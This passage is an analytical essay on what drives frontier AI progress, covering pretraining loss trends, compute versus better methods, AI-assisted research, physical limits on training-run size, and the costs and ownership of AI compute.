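In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. METR has since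 given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The exception in that period was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss OpenAI did not match again until about GPT-5.5. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

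Steady growth in compute alone should not make the trend steepen suddenly, because each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.072, the next tenfold increase by 0.048 and the one after that by 0.032. A sudden steepening means that compute is growing much faster than before, methods are improving much faster, or the measurement is flawed.

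### Why the loss fell so fast in 2026

Larger training runs explain part of the fall in loss. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run, and GPT-4.5 was earlier evidence that a bigger model would lower the loss. But OpenAI did not publish the training compute of the 13 models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against FLOP instead of dates, which would largely settle how much of the fall came from compute. If the points lay on one smooth curve, larger runs would explain the fall, but if the later models lay well below the curve of the earlier ones, better methods or data would have to explain the rest.

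OpenAI may also have released several years of gains at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026, when the trend bends. Greg Brockman had described that month's model, known as Spud, as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then apply the research to larger runs in quick succession on chips it already had. On this account, the average rate of progress over the whole period changed much less than the graph suggests.

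AI-assisted research may also help explain the fall in loss in 2026, since AI models now write much of the code for experiments and run many of them. The loss record cannot confirm this, because faster research and a backlog of earlier research would both appear as a steep fall. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. This forecast does not show how much AI contributed to the fall in 2026.

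The graph may not measure progress accurately. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the same code takes 10% fewer tokens, the average loss per token is 11% higher even when the model predicts the code equally well. This could hide progress in 2024, making the early trend look too flat, but it could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. OpenAI also admits that the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. The sample consists of code, so if the training data included more code, the fall in loss would overstate the improvement in the model's general ability.

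Delayed gains combined with larger runs seem the most likely main explanation. They fit the timing and the long flat stretch without assuming a sudden change in how fast researchers work. Under this explanation, the progress still came from both compute and methods, in proportions that only OpenAI can calculate.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve, which runs from Claude 1 to unreleased models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now the company's chief science officer, presented it. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because each company used its own test data and units.

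Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR found the change less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. OpenAI's flat stretch therefore probably reflects its own difficulties and choices rather than a general limit that pretraining reached in 2023.

### GPT-4o and o3: what pretraining loss misses

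OpenAI's models became much more useful during years when their pretraining loss hardly changed. For example, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. According to Techkoll, he found that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised capability scores with almost no change in loss. The capability indexes of Epoch AI and METR also show no correspondingly steep rise to match the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, so progress in that skill could raise test scores in years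 when pretraining does not improve.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. In the space of a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and let them spend more computation on each answer. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so models may have less chance to benefit from these changes.

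The gains from reinforcement learning and long answers are evidence against pretraining compute as the sole driver of progress, but not against compute in general, because both methods use a lot of it. Compute's share of the gains depends on the model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used less than 4% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so its large gain came mainly from the new method. By the time of Grok 4, xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so compute could account for a larger share of the gain. OpenAI has not said where o3 fell between the two.

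### Anthropic's faster progress

A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying what drives progress at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

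The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why the team ruled out training compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The evidence for a lasting speed-up therefore comes largely from unreleased models.

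In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous blogger observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. A simpler explanation than AI assistance may be that both doublings came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak.

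METR's finding concerns the change in the speed of progress, so even if it is right, compute could still supply much of the progress itself. Suppose growth in training compute contributes one unit of progress a year and better methods contribute another. If compute keeps growing at the same rate while methods improve three times as fast as before, annual progress doubles from two units to four. The whole speed-up then comes from better methods, although compute still supplies a quarter of the progress.

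Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same reasoning to estimate that Anthropic's methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, and compute for experiments follows its old trend, labour must become about four to nine times as productive to produce that speedup.

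### Compute for experiments

The assumption about experiments matters a great deal. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the starting point is a formula proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress in methods ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. They can now prepare four times as many experiments, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips:

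| | Labour | Compute for experiments | Speed of progress in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With AI assistance | 4 | 1 | 2.1 |
| With AI assistance and more chips | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the increase comes from labour and 45% from compute. If the 80% that METR credits to AI is split in the same proportions, 44% comes from AI labour and 36% from compute.

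Tadepalli inferred the extra chips from what a sensible company would do. If chips were scarce, or Anthropic needed them for customers, it would have added fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. How to divide the credit also depends on the question being asked. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would have had fewer experiments worth running, so one could reasonably credit AI with the whole increase. The separate contribution of compute matters more for deciding how many chips a company should buy or whether a government should limit them.

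The compute used to discover better methods complicates every estimate of progress in methods. Chinchilla's advice on model size, FineWeb's text filters and the reinforcement learning method of Khatri and colleagues all came from trial runs. Ho and colleagues credit such discoveries to methods, but the training compute of a final model does not include the experiments behind them.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many more discoveries researchers make when they have more compute for experiments. Companies have increased their staff, their chips and their use of AI at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects using their records. Researchers could measure the effect of compute by giving otherwise similar teams different amounts of it and comparing the improvements they find. Companies may learn something similar when they divide chips among projects, but they have not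 released the results.

### Judging the three claims

There is strong evidence that more compute was necessary. Magic says its run matched a leading open model with about 50 times less compute, but even that run used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Patel and Han's best data and model recipes from 2025, limited to 20 times AlexNet's compute, produced models that they could usefully test only on easy questions. But the compute needed for any particular result keeps falling, and an amount of compute that only a few companies can afford one year may be affordable for many a few years later.

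Progress required better methods as well as more compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same training compute, and an LSTM would have fallen further behind the transformer with every increase in scale. Without methods for splitting models across chips and recovering from failures, 100,000 chips could not have trained one model together. o3 needed reinforcement learning as well as a pretrained model like GPT-4o, and a longer pretraining run of the same kind would not have taught it to reason at length in the same way.

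Compute was probably the largest contributor to improvements in pretraining loss between 2012 and 2023, though the answer depends on the period and the measure. The lowest share Ho and colleagues found for compute was 60%, and results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many gains credited to methods would have been small without larger runs. Any exact percentage is therefore doubtful, since a gain that requires both a better method and a larger run cannot be credited to either one alone.

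Growth in pretraining compute was probably not the main cause of the improvement in OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025, because pretraining loss barely improved while test scores rose sharply. The published evidence is not enough to rank the causes of progress in 2026, because OpenAI has disclosed its models' losses but not the compute used to reach them, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR relied on. Counting experiments as well as final training runs would raise compute's share of the progress in every period, but nobody outside the companies can yet estimate by how much.

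## How much further a single training run can grow

Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year, with a 90% range of four to six. At that rate, the largest run would grow from 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025 to 10^30 in early 2030. Besides the stock of text, the main limits that could slow growth before then are the useful length of a run, electric power, the supply of chips and the time chips need to move data.

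### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has divided the growth since 2018 into three factors. The last column measures each factor's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 27% |

Multiplying the three factors gives growth of 3.6 times a year. This is a little below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. The fivefold figure is for the years since 2020, when growth has been faster.

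Grok 4 is still the largest training run with a published estimate, but it may no longer be the largest. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10^27 FLOP each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Spud. The calculation assumes a company gave one run 300 megawatts (MW), enough for 200,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a similar guess by Ryan Greenblatt and notes that it is roughly on Epoch AI's trend, but reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models.

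When a company discloses nothing about a run, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the compute from the model's test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. In a check on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range extended to a factor of 5. The method does not work for reasoning models, which also use a lot of compute when answering. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI could say only that training probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Errors this large make it hard to tell from a single new model whether growth has slowed.

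### Why nine months is long enough

The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects this growth to stop once runs reach around nine months. A company that starts later can use better chips and methods, and beyond a certain length those improvements help more than the extra training time.

The optimum follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model must be ready on a fixed date, and let T be the length of the run in years. Methods improve 3-fold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year, so waiting raises the value of each day of training at a rate of

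g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) ≈ 1.40 per year

If the design and chips are fixed when the run starts, the result is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when

T = 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a range of 6 to 14 months. The exact length matters little, since by the same formula a run of 6 or 12 months achieves 94% of the best result, and even a 3-month run achieves 67%.

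On current trends, runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If the other factors kept growing as before, training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year (5/1.4). Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

Faster progress in methods would lower the limit on how long a training run should last. If methods improved 9-fold a year instead of the assumed 3-fold, the best length would be 4.8 months. A company whose methods are improving that quickly has good reason to prefer several short runs to one long one.

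### Power and construction

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI estimates that its computing hardware draws 1,246 MW and is equivalent to 1.475 million H100s, counted by peak speed. If the whole site trained one model for nine months at the speed per H100 that Meta achieved with Llama 3, the run would use

1.475 × 10^6 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.37 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP

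That is 28 times the estimate for Grok 4. In practice a site also runs experiments and serves users, and its owner may rent part of it out. According to a SpaceX filing from May, quoted in Willison (2026), Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 while Anthropic rented capacity at the two Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month.

Even larger sites are under construction. These are the largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), ranked by the power available for computing once they are complete:

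| Site | Planned power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Projections of planned capacity are less certain. For example, on 30 October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projected capacity of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

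Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Current plans imply slower growth. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, 2.5 times Colossus 2's capacity 14 months earlier. At the previous pace, the record would grow fourfold in that time.

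Gigawatt sites take about 2.1 years to build, which Epoch AI measures from the first visible land clearing or construction until the whole site, including cooling, can draw 1,000 MW. A site needed in early 2030 could therefore break ground as late as the beginning of 2028, so today's list of projects does not show how much capacity will exist in 2030. Companies can shorten the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. At Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

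### A growing share of the world's chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The largest runs have grown faster than the chip supply because each has used only a small part of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. The 200,000-GPU cluster that xAI used for Grok 4 was a little over 1% of the world's capacity. A developer can therefore make a run larger by using more of its own chips for it, or by obtaining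 a larger share of the world's supply.

This can last for several years, but not indefinitely. Suppose that runs stop lengthening, their compute still grows fivefold a year and the world's chip capacity grows 2.5-fold. The largest run's share then doubles every year:

| End of year | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.25% |
| 2027 | 5% |
| 2029 | 20% |
| 2030 | 40% |
| 2032 | 160% |

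In practice, a single training run can use only a fraction of US AI data centre capacity. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* assumed that the leading company might have a third of that capacity and devote 80% of its share to one run, or 26% of the total. In the table, the largest run passes 26% during 2030. It could reach the practical limit earlier if customers' demand for AI services leaves less capacity for training.

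After that, runs could grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless the supply itself sped up. That would be extremely expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP, and a dollar buys roughly 49% more chip performance each year. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and all of it buys computing power at that improving rate, it would have to grow as follows:

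| Yearly growth in computing power sold | Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times | $5 trillion |
| 4 times | 2.7 times | $19 trillion |
| 5 times | 3.4 times | $38 trillion |

The last figure exceeds today's US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically. Even continuing the present trend in supply, as in the first row, requires far more investment than companies have made so far.

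### When moving data sets the pace

Even with unlimited chips and power, a developer could divide the work only so finely. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled the largest run that could finish in three months with H100s and the training methods of the time. Above about 10^28 FLOP, chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data, and above about 10^31 FLOP the run cannot finish within three months.

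Part of the delay occurs inside each chip. An H100 can perform about 10^15 multiplications and additions per second in 8-bit arithmetic but can move only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to or from its main memory. To stay busy, it needs about 299 operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ operations and moves at least 3n² bytes, two matrices in and one out, so the number of operations per byte is

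n³ / 3n² = n/3

This reaches 299 when n is about 900. Spreading a run over more chips cuts the matrices into smaller blocks, and once n is much smaller than 900 for each block, the chip's arithmetic units have to wait for data. With smaller blocks, each chip also exchanges more data with the others per operation.

The batch cannot grow as fast as the cluster, so making everything larger does not solve the problem. The next table extrapolates the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and the critical-batch formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted, far beyond the range where anyone has tested them. It assumes the same speed per chip as in Llama 3's training and a run of three months.

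| | 10^28 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed | 3.2 million | 3.2 billion |
| Tokens per batch | 116 million | 586 million |
| Updates, one after another | 1.6 million | 9.9 million |
| Time available per update | 5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The larger run has a thousand times as many chips but a batch only five times as large, and it must complete each update in a sixth of the time. Each exchange between chips has a fixed delay, and these delays add up across the layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the resulting limit the latency wall.

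At fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, the largest run would reach the lower threshold of 10^28 FLOP in 2027. That threshold assumes ordinary links between servers, and the paper estimates that specialised faster links, already available in 2024, would raise it to about 10^30. Fast links joining 72 GPUs instead of 8 are a step in that direction. Better hardware could raise the limits by at most another factor of about 100. Going further would require much larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers, and nobody knows how far developers can change either without making training less efficient.

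The model leaves out some operations, such as attention, so real runs may run into problems earlier than it predicts. But the machines that generate attempts for reinforcement learning don't exchange gradients, so a run with a large reinforcement learning stage could use more compute in total.

### Is the 2030 forecast on course?

Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which was in turn about 10,000 times that of GPT-2. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

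| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power seemed likely to run short first. Epoch AI started from Llama 3's 16,000 GPUs, which needed 27 MW at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work per watt and runs to last 3 times as long:

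27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

It rounded this to 6 gigawatts (GW). The largest site now planned, Fairwater Wisconsin, would draw about 2.7 GW including cooling, less than half the forecast requirement. However, developers can join several sites, and OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in total in 2027. If that total is 12 GW and one run gets a third of it, the run would have 4 GW three years ahead of the deadline.

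Efficiency is also improving as expected. Based on its planned figures, Hyperion would do about three times as much computing per watt as Llama 3's cluster, two years before 2030.

The required growth is slower than the recent trend. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP at these dates:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Date |
|---|---|
| 5 times | Early 2029 |
| 3.6 times (runs stop lengthening) | Early 2030 |
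| 3 times | End of 2030 |
| 2.5 times (growth of chip supply) | Early 2032 |

Even the last case could meet the forecast if runs lasted nine months instead of about 100 days, because that alone would multiply their compute by 2.7. The build-out is therefore roughly on course to make such a run possible if investment keeps growing.

It is less clear whether a developer will choose to train on that scale. If GPT-6 Astra used 100,000 chips for 100 days at the speed Nvidia reached in its 2026 software test, its training took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4 fourteen months earlier. OpenAI said it used "more than" 100,000 chips and did not give the length of the run, so the true figure could be several times higher. A nine-month run on the whole Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has 1.02 million H100-equivalents, could use about ten times the 9 × 10^26 FLOP estimate.

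Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leading developers use much of their compute for experiments, to find a good method before committing to a long run. It also notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. A developer that can get the same improvement from better methods has less reason to pay for the largest possible run.

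### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

Epoch AI expects that leading developers could run out of spare chips to absorb within a few years, and that slower growth in their compute could then slow the growth of model capabilities. Training runs will also probably stop getting longer, which could also slow it. Neither argument includes an estimate of how long capabilities would be delayed, but we can estimate this roughly using effective compute, the product of training compute and compute efficiency.

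If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in compute falls to 2.5-fold, effective compute grows only 7.5-fold:

| Effective compute a capability needs, relative to today | Wait at 15-fold growth | Wait at 7.5-fold growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 11 months |
| 1 million times | 5.1 years | 6.9 years | 21 months |

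A slowdown would therefore barely affect what developers achieve in the next year, but it could delay capabilities expected further in the future by years. The calculation assumes that a given capability requires a fixed amount of effective compute. This is doubtful because reinforcement learning can raise test scores without lowering pretraining loss.

Efficiency gains could make up for the lost compute. In this example, efficiency would have to improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the top of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 6. If methods at Anthropic are improving two to three times as fast as before, as Ajeya Cotra estimates, that would be more than enough. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall". Even if spending stayed constant, the world's stock of chips would grow for years, new chips would be better than old ones, and companies could keep developing and training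 new models.

But efficiency may not keep rising at the same rate when growth in compute slows, because researchers need chips for experiments and many improvements help mainly in large runs. Better methods could probably offset a moderate slowdown for some time, especially if AI systems do more of the research. They are unlikely to offset a complete halt in that growth for long, unless new methods depend much less on scale than the transformer did.

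## Who can build a frontier model

xAI's Colossus cluster held 200,000 chips in March 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put the cost of its hardware at about $7 billion, while the Grok 4 training run cost perhaps half a billion. A company that wants to build a frontier model therefore has to raise far more than the price of the run, or find a cloud company willing to rent it the machines. It needs:

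- tens of thousands of chips or more, all available at once for months
- enough electricity at one site, or at a few sites with fast links between them
- a network that keeps the chips from waiting for one another
- engineers who can keep a run going when hardware fails many times a day
- money for experiments, and for runs that fail or never lead to a product

A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

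### The cost of a training run

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. They counted electricity and hardware depreciation during the final training run. These costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, though the hardware used to train it cost about $800 million to buy. On average, chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

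For GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models, the team also estimated the cost of staff and experiments. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and GPT-4 had 284. Over the same period, the hardware cost of developing a model, including experiments, rose from $4 million to $90 million.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Yet Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, shows that as of July 2026 the most expensive run with a published estimate had cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have made it 18 times as expensive as GPT-4. The most likely reason for the gap is that developers have stopped disclosing enough about their largest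 runs for anyone to estimate their cost.

Grok 4 is the largest run that outsiders have priced. Renting 246 million H100-hours at $2 each gives the $490 million mentioned earlier. For a company that owns its chips, the method of Cottier and colleagues works as follows:

1. Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip with its share of the servers and network.
2. Dividing 246 million hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 28,100 chip-years.
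3. Chips lose value as better ones appear. Cottier and colleagues assumed a rate of 0.32 a year, at which a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year. The loss during the run is then 28,100 × $35,000 × 0.32, or about $315 million.
4. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, this adds $40 million.

The total is about $355 million. Chip performance per dollar has grown faster since 2023, by 49% a year, which raises the rate of loss to 0.40 and the total to about $430 million. Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives $490 million, the same as its rental estimate. These figures exclude salaries and experiments.

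### Experiments cost more than the final run

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI, with the cost of training the models each company released:

| Company | Period | Spending on compute for research and training | Share spent on final runs |
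|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on smaller-scale tests, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's, for example, falls to about 12% without its video models, because their training compute is uncertain. But all three companies spent at least four times as much on compute for research and training as on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a ratio between 1.2 and 4, though for the development of one model rather than a year of a company's research.

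Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. In March 2025, about 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% was in China. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, because many owners publish nothing. Companies are more secretive than governments, so the companies' true share is probably higher.

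Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), whose estimates are based on chip sales, attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about a quarter of the total. The five companies' combined share was 63% in Epoch AI's figures for early 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Pilz and colleagues found a much higher share for China, 15%, partly because they counted machines located in the country, using an incomplete sample from nine months earlier, while Epoch AI counted chips bought by Chinese companies. Epoch AI's figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

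OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. They rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a developer can reach the frontier without owning a data centre if investors and customers will pay the rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers:

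| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably operating at the time. That total assumes buyers took three months to install new chips. If they took six, Epoch AI calculates that only about 12 million were operating, and the five developers' share was about half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

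### Universities and public clusters

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 GPUs. The most expensive government machines since then, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth as much as Colossus. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. At those rates the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

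Universities have lost ground, as have publicly owned computers. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the academic share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Researchers can rent chips from cloud companies, but 4,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each cost about $5.8 million a month, which few research grants could cover.

The Swiss model Apertus shows how far a public project can go. Its 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 million GPU-hours on 4,096 GPUs, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. Its training compute was about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6ND. This is a sixth of the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model and about 1/80 of the estimated compute for Grok 4.

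A government or university that needs a model for its own languages can spend far less by starting from somebody else's. The developers of Llama-SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages, continued the training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on another 200 billion tokens. The table prices several projects at $2 per chip-hour, ignoring differences between chips:

| Project | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
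|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-SEA-LION, 70 billion parameters (adapting an existing model) | 192 | 76,000 | $0.15 million |
| MiniMax-M1 (reinforcement learning only) | 512 | 258,000 | $0.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 4,096 | About 6 million | $12 million |
| Grok 4 | Up to 200,000 | 246 million | $490 million |

### DeepSeek-V3: what $5.6 million paid for

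DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known evidence against the claim that only a few very rich companies can compete. DeepSeek reported performance close to that of the leading models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training as $5.576 million, for 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The H800 was a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

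The number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported is plausible. Its model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of the reported figure. DeepSeek had found an economical design, but its run was consistent with what was already known about training costs.

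The $5.6 million covers only the final run. It leaves out:

- earlier research and experiments. If the final run made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the full amount was roughly $25 million to $58 million.
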